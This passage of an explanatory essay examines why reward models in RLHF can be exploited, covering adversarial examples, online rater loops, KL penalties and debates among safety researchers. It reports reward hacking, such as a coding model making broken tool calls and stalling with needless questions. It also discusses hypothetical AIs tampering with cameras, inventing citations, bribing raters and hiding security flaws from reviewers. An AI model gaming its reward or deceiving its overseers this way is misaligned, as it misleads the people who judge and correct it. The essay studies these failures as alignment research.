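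Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions of variation these images have. They found about 250 for the most robust networks and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for an ordinary network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. The number for photographs probably understates the range of images that people would accept, since people also recognize a dog in a cartoon or a pencil sketch. But the failure is clear without this estimate, because anyone can see that a patch of noise is not an airplane. It resembles the gibberish that outscored good answers, and adversarial training does little to prevent it because it supplies correct labels only for images close to photographs.

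### The dispute over squiggles

People already disagreed in 2018 about whether training could remove such errors. In a comment that year on a summary of Christiano's research agenda, Yudkowsky said he expected gradient descent, the step-by-step method that fits a network to its data, to leave "weird squiggles" in what the network learns. He meant special inputs that look like typical training data but get the wrong label. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them, and wrote that "you cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power".

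Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed picture correctly probably takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Bartoldson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial images, and fitted a formula that predicts robust accuracy from network size and the quantity and quality of the data. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the estimate for people, with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching the human figure would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

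If the formula holds, Christiano was right that capacity and data would remove most of the errors, at least for small perturbations of tiny photographs. But no developer could afford the required training with current methods, so those errors would remain in any network someone could build. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, since the largest training runs used around 10^21 operations, a billion times fewer than the formula requires.

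The two 90% figures could agree partly by coincidence. The human figure comes from pictures made to fool one particular network, and attacking a better network would produce different pictures. Attacks on ordinary networks barely affect people, but attacks on robust networks can change what people see. Human accuracy might therefore fall as the networks improve, and the accuracy needed to match people would then be lower than it looks now.

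Zack Davis revisited the dispute in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) and took the wormhole experiment as a clue in Christiano's favor. If an attack on a robust network also changes what people see, the network's boundaries between categories must be close to people's. Davis concluded that better and perhaps more expensive methods may fix adversarial examples, and that they need not be a reason to reject the whole approach of training networks on data. He called his own eyes "inexpert" and thought it might still be too early to decide.

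His reading is plausible for pictures close to photographs, but the noise images that Salvatore and colleagues published two years later make it doubtful for other pictures. These images are not the squiggles that Yudkowsky described, because noise does not look like typical training data. However, optimizing a policy for a high score would favor any input that scores well, whether or not it looks like training data.

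Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, was not convinced by Davis's argument. He suspected that adversarial training fixes symptoms, such as reliance on fine texture, without correcting the underlying difference between networks and people. Another commenter objected that this difference shrinks as networks grow. In a test where an object's shape and texture conflict, one very large model classified by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Dai asked whether such a model would also resemble people on inputs unlike its training data, which the test could not show.

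### Judging text without a distance rule

Dai's more serious objection was that adversarial training may have no counterpart for judgments of value. Developers who use it need to know which attacks to expect and the correct answer for every attacked input. In vision, the distance rule provides both, since the attacker may make any change up to a certain size and the original label stays correct. Dai pointed out that no such rule exists for judging how good a situation is, and that an AI system trying to improve its score might be able to change anything about the situation.

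The same is true of a reward model that scores text. Adding the word "not" to medical advice barely changes the text but can make the advice dangerous, while rewriting every sentence may not affect its quality. Another commenter on Davis's essay made a similar point about business plans, where a tiny change can sometimes decide whether a company succeeds. Davis replied that the boundary still exists even if it is irregular, and that a system could in principle learn it. Even if that is true, a developer who wants to train on attacked answers would still need to find out which side of the boundary each one is on.

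Developers have partial substitutes. Wu and colleagues assumed that an answer and its paraphrase deserve similar scores, and Bukharin and colleagues assumed that an answer found by their attack is worse than an ordinary one. These rules help against flaws that someone can describe in advance, but they cannot correct the raters' own errors. If raters overrate a polished wrong answer, a reward model that follows the paraphrase rule will overrate that answer's paraphrases too.

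The obvious alternative is to ask people about the attacked answers. Dai thought this would be slow and costly because current networks need so many examples. He also thought it would be risky because people may have adversarial examples of their own, and he cited the wormhole experiment to support this. In vision, for example, Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million pictures, all of which the training procedure attacked and labeled automatically. At one second per picture, a person would need almost 16 years without a break to label them by hand, and reading an answer takes much longer than a second.

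## Returning to human raters during training

A developer may not need to label millions of attacked answers in advance. Once the policy finds an exploit during training, its answers start to use the exploit, and raters can then judge those answers. The reward model could have any number of flaws elsewhere, so long as it agrees with the raters about the answers the policy currently writes and about slightly different ones. This defense of the human-level bar therefore requires much less of the reward model than the earlier ones.

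### How the loop repairs a reward model

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online RLHF as the usual training steps repeated in rounds. In each round, a rater compares two answers from the current policy, then the developer refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and trains the policy again. In offline RLHF, the developer collects every comparison before training the policy.

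*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that a reward model has to stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will reach. Nobody knows in advance which parts those are, so comparisons collected offline mostly miss them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise says that offline training is limited by the coverage of its dataset. Online training instead collects comparisons of outputs the policy has produced during training.

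Returning to human raters during training corrects imitation error but not rater error. In the earlier medical example, a policy trained against the worst reward model would drift toward the nonsense string, which would then appear in the pairs that raters see. They would reject it, and the refitted model would score it lower. The polished wrong answer would also appear, but the raters prefer it to the sound answer, so each new comparison would reinforce the mistake.

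*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* also proves, under mild assumptions, that the policy's total shortfall from the best possible policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The theorem treats the raters' choices as coming from a "preference oracle", so it guarantees a policy that the raters like, which is a good policy only if they judge well.

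### Greenblatt and Gleave on what a weak judge costs

In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used this loop to argue against FAR.AI's essay on vulnerable systems. He wrote that online RLHF needs humans, rather than a reward model, to withstand the AI, and he called this "a pretty different problem". He argued that a weak reward model only lowers sample efficiency, which is how much training gains from each human label, so the developer has to buy more labels.

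To check his understanding, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether the policy exploits the reward model, raters see the exploit, their verdicts correct the model, and the model becomes robust after enough repetitions. Greenblatt agreed except on the last point, because he thought the reward model would always fail under enough optimization. But each batch of human labels lets the developer optimize a little further before the next batch, so the policy can reach good behavior in small steps even if the reward model is never right about everything.

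Gleave agreed that the finished product is the policy, so the reward model's leftover flaws don't matter in themselves, but he disagreed about how many labels the raters would have to provide. That number could grow exponentially with the complexity of the exploits if raters had to label most of them one by one, but would grow only linearly if the reward model generalized well from each correction.

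Suppose an exploit is a combination of 20 features that an answer can have or lack, such as repeating the prompt or omitting punctuation. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If correcting the reward model on one combination teaches it nothing about the others, raters may have to label them all, which would take one person almost nine years of full-time work at a minute per label. If the reward model instead learns how much each feature should count, about 20 comparisons are enough, each between two answers that differ in one feature. Adding ten more features would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024 but require only about ten more comparisons.

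Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes. Raters disagree, so each of the 20 comparisons would need repeating, and if pairs of features also matter, there are 190 pairs to check. But the policy might never produce most of the million combinations, so those would not need checking. Bukharin and colleagues' retraining stopped one attacker after two rounds with about 1,000 adversarial answers. That looks much closer to the 20-comparison case, though only for the kinds of answer that this attacker produced.

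Greenblatt expected returning to human raters to be cheap. He thought sample efficiency was already adequate and improved as models grew, and that companies had a strong commercial incentive to improve it further. Gleave replied that people may be seeing only the tasks on which RLHF works. A large language model has often learned a task before RLHF begins, so a few labels are enough to bring the ability out. Teaching it to do something much better than any human would take far more training, and fresh human labels for all of it would cost too much. Developers would then rely on the reward model for longer, and the policy would exploit it. Greenblatt doubted that so much more training would be needed, because a system that models human writers well enough may already have to be smarter than they are.

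Gleave also thought that current reward models were not robust enough, even granting that they need to be robust only around the current policy, in the region that training is likely to explore. A policy could find an exploit and settle into it before the raters' corrections arrived. He saw no reason why the loop, which is accidental adversarial training, should do better than deliberate adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable. The loop does have one advantage, since it has to defend against only the current policy rather than every attacker.

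The repair also depends on raters who can tell that something is wrong. Gleave pointed out that it stops working once outputs become too complex for people to judge, and that developers would then have to rely on other AI systems for help. Greenblatt thought his own argument also covered AI-assisted judging. Gleave thought the best case for that view was that a helper system could copy the human verdict where people have one and answer "I don't know" everywhere else, including on adversarial inputs. That is easier than judging adversarial inputs correctly, but the helper would still have to recognize them, and Gleave believed that problem was far from solved.

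### Whether exploiting the reward model is dangerous

Gleave listed three ways in which RLHF can fail. The raters may reward the wrong thing, for example because the AI fooled them. The reward model may mispredict the raters and reward something they would have rejected. Or training may produce a policy that is capable enough to be dangerous and pursues some goal other than a high score. He found all three plausible and saw no reason to be much less worried about the reward model than about the other two.

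Greenblatt argued that if the reward model mispredicts the raters, the policy turns out somewhat less useful, and he could not see how that would lead to disaster. A policy doesn't need to be clever to find this kind of exploit, so the exploit should also appear early, while the systems are still weak and their developers have a commercial motive to fix it. He was assuming that no single output does irreparable harm. If an output could do such harm, a correction in the next round would come too late, and he agreed that a judge that never errs would be valuable for blocking such outputs.

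Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior for a while during training might strengthen some part of the policy that works against its developers. When raters later penalize the behavior, training might remove that part, or might only teach it to hide better. Greenblatt thought that occasionally being trained to find different exploits would have little effect on how a system behaves elsewhere. After they talked, Gleave partly came to agree. He wrote that, at worst, the loop would never settle and the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He thought the approach would probably work with enough human data, though the amount needed could still be a serious obstacle.

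Both men therefore accept that the loop can bring the reward model close to its raters on the outputs the policy currently produces, but they disagree about how much this would cost. The argument then depends mainly on Greenblatt's condition that humans can withstand the AI. Each round removes exploits that raters can recognize, so a growing share of the remaining exploits are ones they can't recognize, and some evidence suggests that trained policies do find these.

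### What the KL penalty adds

Gleave thought the best reason why RLHF might manage without a robust judge was the KL penalty. With this penalty, training rewards an output x not with R(x) alone but with

R(x) − β log[p(x) / p₀(x)],

where p(x) is the probability that the policy writes x, p₀(x) is the probability that the starting model does, and β sets the size of the charge. If the policy becomes a thousand times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the charge on that answer is 6.9β points.

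The best policy under this rule multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(R(x)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the medical example, the worst reward model gave the sound answer 8, the polished wrong answer 9 and the nonsense string 10. Suppose the starting model writes the sound answer nine times in ten, the nonsense with probability 10^−30, and the wrong answer the rest of the time.

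| Policy | Sound answer | Polished wrong answer | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 10% | about 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 77% | 23% | about 0 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% | about 0 |
| Best policy, β = 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty keeps the policy from ever writing the nonsense, even though it has the highest score, because the starting model was very unlikely to produce it. The penalty has little effect on the wrong answer, which the starting model wrote quite often. At β = 0.01, it no longer prevents the nonsense either. The penalty therefore works well against exploits that look strange but poorly against those that look normal, which are also more likely to fool raters.

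The penalty also discourages improvements as much as exploits. If the starting model would almost never write the best answer, a strong penalty keeps the policy away from it. A developer who wants abilities well beyond the starting model's therefore has to weaken the penalty, which is where Gleave expected trouble. If the starting model is harmful in some way, staying close to it preserves the harm.

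Some developers penalize the policy for moving away from a recent version of itself instead of from the original model. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually drifts from the original model. Its protection against strange outputs weakens with every round, so developers have to rely more on human labels to prevent them.

### Four rounds with simulated raters

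Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether returning to the raters stops overoptimization. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues had done on a similar scale. In each of four rounds, this model compared answers from the latest policy for each of 1,000 instructions. They then trained a reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters on these comparisons, and trained a policy with 410 million parameters against the smaller reward model. They ran most variants eight times with different random starting points.

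In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from the starting model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The KL penalty at that distance was only 0.02 points, because β was 0.0001, and a gap that small would not noticeably shift a rater's choice. By the fourth round, every method of refreshing the labels kept the true score positive, even far from the starting model. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score narrowed each round, mostly in the first three, but a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

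The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. This gave the reward model four times as many labels by the end, and more labels reduce overoptimization even when they are not fresh. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also improved a good deal over the first round, so the freshness of the labels must also have helped.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the small and the large reward model, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions first converged as the policy trained, then diverged as it moved away from the labeled answers. This fits Greenblatt's picture of a reward model that is accurate near the labeled answers and wrong further away, so a developer who stops collecting labels but keeps training will again have a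 policy that exploits the reward model's errors.

An experiment by Wolf and colleagues shows that better labels alone may not undo the damage from overoptimization. When they began each round from the policy that the previous round had produced, that policy could not recover after overoptimizing a second time. Its outputs had lost their variety, so it explored little, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable method, although it discards whatever the policy had learned. Gleave had proposed much the same remedy in 2023. He suggested training the policy, letting raters judge the result, then rolling the policy back and training it again with the corrected reward model, so that the policy keeps nothing it learned from being rewarded for an exploit. He expected this to need many more labels. Wolf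 and colleagues' experiment doesn't show a policy learning to hide anything.

### Fresh labels after every 64 comparisons

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a faster loop than four rounds, updating both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In place of human raters, they used a larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

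Their best method also chose which answers to compare. For each request, the policy wrote sixteen answers, and a hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which answer the rater would choose in every possible pair. The simulated rater then judged the pair on which the predictions varied most. One request asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

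This supports Greenblatt's expectation that sample efficiency would keep improving. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but they get that thousandfold gain by extending two fitted curves well past the data. The baseline is also weak, since offline RLHF improves very slowly as labels accumulate. The projection does not establish how many labels a developer needs for a policy that raters cannot fault, and a tenfold reduction in labels would help little if Gleave's exponential case held.

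Frequent labels were not enough to keep training stable. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier online methods "tank", meaning that performance climbs for a number of batches and then collapses. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly encourages the policy to repeat the answers it has just written. The constant doesn't change the reward model, so the collapse may have had more to do with unstable updates than with exploits. The method also has a KL penalty, but it is measured from a running average of the policy's recent versions, so it slows the policy's drift without tying it to the starting model.

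In both experiments, the simulated rater supplied the labels and also judged the final policy, so no policy could fool it. The experiments therefore assume Greenblatt's condition from the start. They show that returning to such a rater removes most, but not all, of the imitation error near the policy.

### How often developers refresh the judge

Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about current practice. Greenblatt said that developers already collect labels during training to avoid such exploits, while Gleave thought that developers found this a nuisance and did as little of it as possible. Wolf and colleagues describe repeated rounds as widespread in industry, but few developers publish a schedule.

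*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system with millions of users. Its developers produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and judged them by human comparisons, reward-model scores and how much people used them. If the developers train each version hard against its reward model, a great deal of optimization can happen in the month between corrections.

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, described a far faster cycle. In place of raters' verdicts, it turns users' interactions with the current version of its coding model, Composer, into rewards, and it produces a new version every five hours. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often as a result and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

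According to the same summary, the model learned to exploit the rewards. It issued broken tool calls (commands to other programs) that kept it from getting a negative reward, and it delayed editing by asking needless questions, presumably because nobody can reject an edit that the model never made. A five-hour cycle did not prevent these exploits, but the developers noticed them and the product still improved, which is roughly what Greenblatt predicted for exploits that people can see. Neither trick would have fooled a person who was asked whether the model had done its job. The weakness was in how behavior was converted into a score, and fresh data from users is converted the same way every time.

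A rising reward score does not show whether new human ratings are keeping the reward model accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system on human judgments kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Those judgments would show if the reward model had drifted from its raters, but they come from people with the same blind spots as the raters.

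### Turner's case against searching for high grades

Alex Turner gave a more radical answer in 2022. He expects no judge to withstand such a search, so he argued that developers should not build systems that look for whatever a judge rates highest. He objected to systems whose own decisions aim at high ratings, but not to using a judge to train a system.

He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve being near the gym slightly higher than they deserve. The child who cares about ratings starts spending time there. As he grows more capable, he finds larger errors in her judgment, until his best plan has nothing to do with school. The other child has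 no reason to look for such errors, because exploiting them would not count as working hard.

The damage depends on the amount of search. Someone in a bad mood may make a small mistake when choosing among three research projects, but a system that searches an enormous space of plans will find the judge's worst error. Turner argues that this holds even for better judges. If a panel of enhanced humans studied each plan for 5,000 years, some plan in so large a space would still impair them all and make them return a huge number. He also rejects the argument that judging is safer because it is easier than inventing, since that advantage disappears when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to mislead it.

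The alternative is to train a system to value the thing itself. Turner thinks these values don't have to be perfect. A person who likes candy would still like it after losing some of the habits behind that preference, and doesn't look for the object that would most excite those habits. Similarly, a system that wants to make diamonds would avoid plans that trick it into seeing diamonds where there are none, because those plans produce fewer diamonds. He suggests taking a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds.

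Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that this seems to remove the conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer. The system will pursue whatever fits its own concept of diamonds, which may differ from the programmer's. If it finds some odd object that fits its concept, it has found an excellent way to make diamonds by that standard. By the programmer's standard, it has exploited an edge case, just as it would have exploited a separate judge. Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied to simple judges that never change, not to judges in general. After the two talked, Turner attributed part of the disagreement to his own unclear writing and specified that he meant systems whose main or only goal is the grade.

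Turner's distinction may matter a great deal for how a system behaves after training, but it helps less during RLHF. The training algorithm shifts the policy toward high-scoring outputs whatever the policy values, so it reinforces any exploit the policy stumbles on, even if the policy wasn't looking for one. An imperfect judge might still instill good enough values if training stops early or the raters correct it often. None of the experiments with repeated feedback measured what the policies valued, so they don't show which of the two children such training produces. Byrnes's objection also applies directly to systems that learn from human verdicts. If raters who are swayed by polish teach a policy what good medical advice is, the policy could sincerely value good advice, never look for a flaw in any judge, and still give the polished wrong answer.

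## A perfect copy of the rater: what it inherits and how it is exposed

A reward model with no imitation error is a perfect copy of its raters, so it exactly meets the human-level bar. It also inherits every rater weakness that affects a score, including some that have little to do with judging quality.

### Two ways to label a video

In 2015 Paul Christiano compared two systems that label videos. The first predicts the label a person would give. The second connects descriptions with videos in roughly the way a person's mind does, so it looks for an apple before it answers "apple". The two agree on ordinary videos, but they can differ on a video that contains no fruit, only text offering $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. Some raters would take the money, and for them the first system's correct prediction is "apple". The second system wouldn't give that label, because it finds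 no apple in the video.

Fooling the predictor is also cheaper than bribing a person. A bribe costs $100 each time, but the predictor only forecasts what a person who expected the money would do, so nobody has to pay it.

Only the predictor is a perfect copy, with R equal to H everywhere. The other system disagrees with the raters about videos that corrupt them, which counts as imitation error but brings it closer to V. Christiano thought that which system emerges could depend on the kind of program training favors. A search for the program with the shortest description would tend to find the predictor, while a search for the smallest circuit, which limits computation, would tend to find the system that thinks as people do. A neural network does a limited amount of computation per answer, which is a mild reason to hope that training would produce the system that thinks as people do.

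### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, developed the same contrast for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that operates a high-security building to protect a diamond. For each sequence of actions, the AI predicts what the security camera will show. A second model predicts how people would rate that footage, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. People would rate that footage highly, and so would a perfect copy of them.

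The part of the system that predicts the footage must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it could not predict what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The developer can train it only on scenes in which people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those scenes:

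- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's own picture of the room into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage.

When the footage shows everything that matters, both reporters give the same answer. After someone has tampered with the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

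Christiano and colleagues thought training could plausibly produce the translator, since the predictor already has to understand the scene and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But if the raters' labels are all correct, both reporters fit them equally well. If the raters ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistake. Suppose the raters label 10,000 scenes and get 100 of them wrong in a predictable way. The simulator then matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,900.

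The developer could install more cameras or ask the raters to look more carefully. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but insufficient, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat the extra cameras too. They also dislike that the developer would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

### Yudkowsky's argument from systematic errors

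In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human feedback in general and argues that perfectly maximizing human approval would be fatal. Raters' mistakes are systematic, so the best explanation of their verdicts must also predict the mistakes. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimizer. A better learning algorithm would therefore only learn the errors more exactly.

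Even people who know the field have found the argument hard to follow. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* began because one participant, while carefully rereading Yudkowsky's list, felt that he really did not understand this item.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional conversation between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist. Doomimir expects training to produce systems that model how they earn approval instead of adopting the goals their developers intended. Simplicia finds it plausible in theory that systematic errors in the ratings favor systems that game them, but doubts that anyone can work out the consequences without evidence about how networks learn. In the comments, the author and a reader continued the argument in the two characters' voices.

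Simplicia mainly replies that current training doesn't search hard enough for the raters' errors to be fatal. She accepts that if someone searched all possible programs for the one that collects the most approval, that program would only try to seize the reward button. But developers start from a model that has learned from internet text, adjust it slightly and stop early. Reinforcement learning makes the model's behavior more like the behavior that earned rewards before, which doesn't require the model to plan how to get more. When the author asked GPT-4 how to get good ratings, it listed eight ways, and the seventh was offering incentives for mislabeling. GPT-4 could therefore suggest bribery, but chat systems don't bribe their raters.

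She also expected the KL penalty to discourage bribes and threats. Another commenter objected that text from the web contains plenty of both, so a model trained on it would not assign them a vanishingly small probability. If the starting model offers a bribe in one answer out of a million and the trained policy does so in half its answers, the penalty is about 13β points for each answer with a bribe. At β = 0.1 that is only 1.3 points, so a moderate rater error could be enough to outweigh it.

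The reader who wrote as Doomimir had a simpler explanation for the absence of bribes, which is that they don't work. Raters know that the model cannot pay them. He recalled an exercise from the Boy Scouts in which one person had to get a partner to open a closed fist just by talking. As far as he remembered, only two people succeeded. One actually handed over a dollar, and the other, the commenter himself, tricked his partner into thinking that the exercise had ended. Threats and empty promises failed. He therefore expected trained systems to exploit errors that raters don't notice, and gave several hypothetical examples:

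- Raters who believe a common falsehood reward answers that repeat it.
- Detailed citations impress raters who have no time to check them, so the system learns to invent citations.
- Raters approve of a plan that works well at first but does great harm later, as leaded gasoline did.

A perfect copy of the raters would make all of these mistakes. A test that relies on human ratings would also miss them, and he pointed out that the summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues was such a test. Another commenter described a system that writes code and earns points for avoiding security holes. Once it can tell which holes its reviewers overlook, it can earn full marks with code that contains only those holes.

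Simplicia doesn't dispute that a model can learn the raters' errors, but relies on the search being limited. One commenter thought that when a strong model learns from a weaker judge, stopping early enough would probably keep its performance from falling on typical tasks, but that performance would also stop improving. Another complained that saying pretraining makes raters easier to exploit means little without saying how much easier, since current systems mostly work. A calculation can at least show how strongly the outcome depends on the amount of search.

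### The same judge under a longer search

Suppose that one candidate answer in 10,000 fools a certain rater, in the sense that the rater prefers it to every sound answer. If the rater reads 50 candidates, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 ≈ 0.5%.

A perfect copy judges each candidate exactly as the rater would. But if a search tries 100,000 candidates against the copy, the exponent becomes 100,000 and the chance rises above 99.99%.

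| Candidates that fool the judge | Chance of success with 50 tries | With 1,000 tries | With 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | above 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 20 million | 0.00025% | 0.005% | 0.5% |

To keep the risk at the rater's 0.5% over 100,000 tries, the copy would have to misjudge no more than one candidate in 20 million, making it 2,000 times harder to fool than the person it replaced. A reward model that only just meets the human-level bar can therefore be much more exploitable in use than its raters were.

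People would do no better under the same search. If 2,000 raters with the same blind spots read 50 candidate answers each, about ten of the 100,000 would fool them. A developer who kept the best-rated answer would almost certainly keep one of those ten. But people score too slowly to make this search practical, while a reward model gives nearly as many scores in a single pass of the gibberish attack.

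The calculation treats the candidates as random draws, so it understates what a search guided by earlier scores can do, as the gibberish attack showed. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to distinguish points on two spheres, one inside the other. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random samples. Yet its learned boundary was wrong in most directions, so it did misclassify some points on the spheres. Trying 100,000 random points would almost certainly have found none of them.

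An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the reward model's weights, can search even more efficiently. For an input with 1,000 adjustable parts, one gradient calculation estimates how a small change to each part would affect the score. Without the weights, an attacker would need about 1,000 queries to collect roughly the same information. In ordinary RLHF the policy receives only scores, so this danger mainly concerns reward models whose weights are public or stolen.

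A perfect copy of single verdicts also leaves out some of the ways people protect themselves. A person remembers previous answers and may become suspicious after seeing the same odd phrase in ten impressive ones. A typical reward model takes in only one request and one answer at a time, so the copy gives an answer the same score the hundred-thousandth time as the first.

A person who has doubts can also ask a colleague. Suppose the colleague catches 99 out of every 100 answers that would fool the rater. Then one candidate in a million fools both people, and a search over 100,000 candidates finds such an answer 9.5% of the time. But if the colleague shares most of the rater's blind spots and catches only half of these answers, the search succeeds more than 99% of the time. A developer could give the copy the same protection by training it on verdicts that raters reached together, though it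 would then inherit the blind spots they share.

### What a developer can do about exposure

A developer can limit how often anyone queries the copy. With 50 candidates per request, the copy has the same 0.5% risk as the rater. A limit works well against outsiders who probe a finished system, since the developer can also block them or investigate an unusual burst of queries. It works less well during training, because the policy improves by trying many outputs, and a strict limit would give up much of the benefit of a reward model.

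Copies are easier to retrain than people, because one correction to the network changes every copy, while 2,000 raters would each have to learn to recognize the trick. But the raters cannot supply the correction, since a perfect copy already agrees with them about everything. It has to come from someone who knows better, such as a specialist, or from later events that reveal the mistake.

A hundred copies could also work in parallel, each examining a different part of a long answer that one person would have to skim. But if they all judge the same thing in the same way, they all give the same verdict and offer less protection than one good colleague.

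Unlike a copy, people also get tired. If a tired rater is ten times easier to fool, so that one candidate in 1,000 succeeds, the risk over 50 candidates rises from 0.5% to almost 5%. That is much higher than the risk for a copy limited to 50 candidates, but still far lower than for a copy that faces 100,000. A manipulator can also win a person's trust over several months and then abuse it, but this doesn't work on a copy that retains nothing between queries.

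Another approach is to accept that the judge will sometimes fail and to limit the damage. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI calls this fault-tolerant alignment and prefers it to making every system robust. FAR.AI considers the approach neglected and plausibly tractable, but acknowledges that more work is needed. It also argues that an exploitable system need not be dangerous if the system's own goals are sound, especially if it can improve itself and repair its weaknesses. This argument is less reassuring for a reward model, because training a policy against the model amounts to searching for those weaknesses.

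### Wei Dai on human values and unfamiliar inputs

The calculation so far assumes a fixed rate of one candidate in 10,000, but the rate could be much higher for candidates unlike anything the raters have seen before. Wei Dai argued that machine learning systems tend to fail on adversarial inputs and in unfamiliar situations. He saw no reason to expect human values to be different, since a human mind consists at least partly of learned components that nobody designed with much foresight. He had previously thought that people behave badly only in rare cases, as if they had software bugs, but the comparison with machine learning convinced him that they probably behave sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behavior. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a similar view, that humans are "safe" only in the sense of having passed tests on "a very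 narrow distribution of inputs".

If one unfamiliar candidate in 100 fools the raters, a search that tries about 500 unfamiliar candidates has a 99% chance of finding one that fools a perfect copy of the raters. Limiting the number of queries would then help much less than keeping the search close to familiar outputs.

A researcher who replied to Dai thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick value judgments to be horribly wrong outside their current surroundings, but people can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice when something is wrong. Dai answered that explicit reasoning can also go wrong for a long time, and that its adversarial inputs might be extremely persuasive but false arguments. He agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two conflict.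 But both can be wrong in the same direction, or one can be confident enough to override the other. Dai thought this safeguard often works against other people, though cults and conspiracy theories show that it can fail, and he doubted it would work under heavier optimization. The researcher mostly agreed, but added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, while networks fail on inputs very close to their training data.

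How much of this safeguard a reward model copies depends on how its raters work. If they spend a minute on each answer, the model learns their quick judgments, which both men trusted least. The model can learn more considered verdicts from raters who think for an hour and discuss the case before judging it, but the developer gets far fewer verdicts for the same money.

Another commenter asked how a person's values could have adversarial inputs. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people or with the facts, but for the purpose of alignment a person's values are the standard. If V means whatever the raters say, rater error is zero by definition and a perfect copy is a perfect judge. One researcher in the discussion with Dai instead called behavior bad if it falls short of an idealized version of ourselves that we would endorse. By that standard a rater can be wrong about value,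 and in the simplest cases the rater already knows it, as when someone takes $100 to call a blank video an apple.

For harder cases, Dai suspected that adversarial training would not be enough. In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, he proposed first solving metaphilosophy, or working out how philosophical reasoning arrives at correct answers. Developers could then use the solution to find and fix people's existing vulnerabilities to adversarial inputs, and to extend human values correctly to unfamiliar situations. Without such a solution, developers who want to correct the raters' values on strange inputs have to ask other people, who may be wrong about the same things.

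## Raters misled by the models they train

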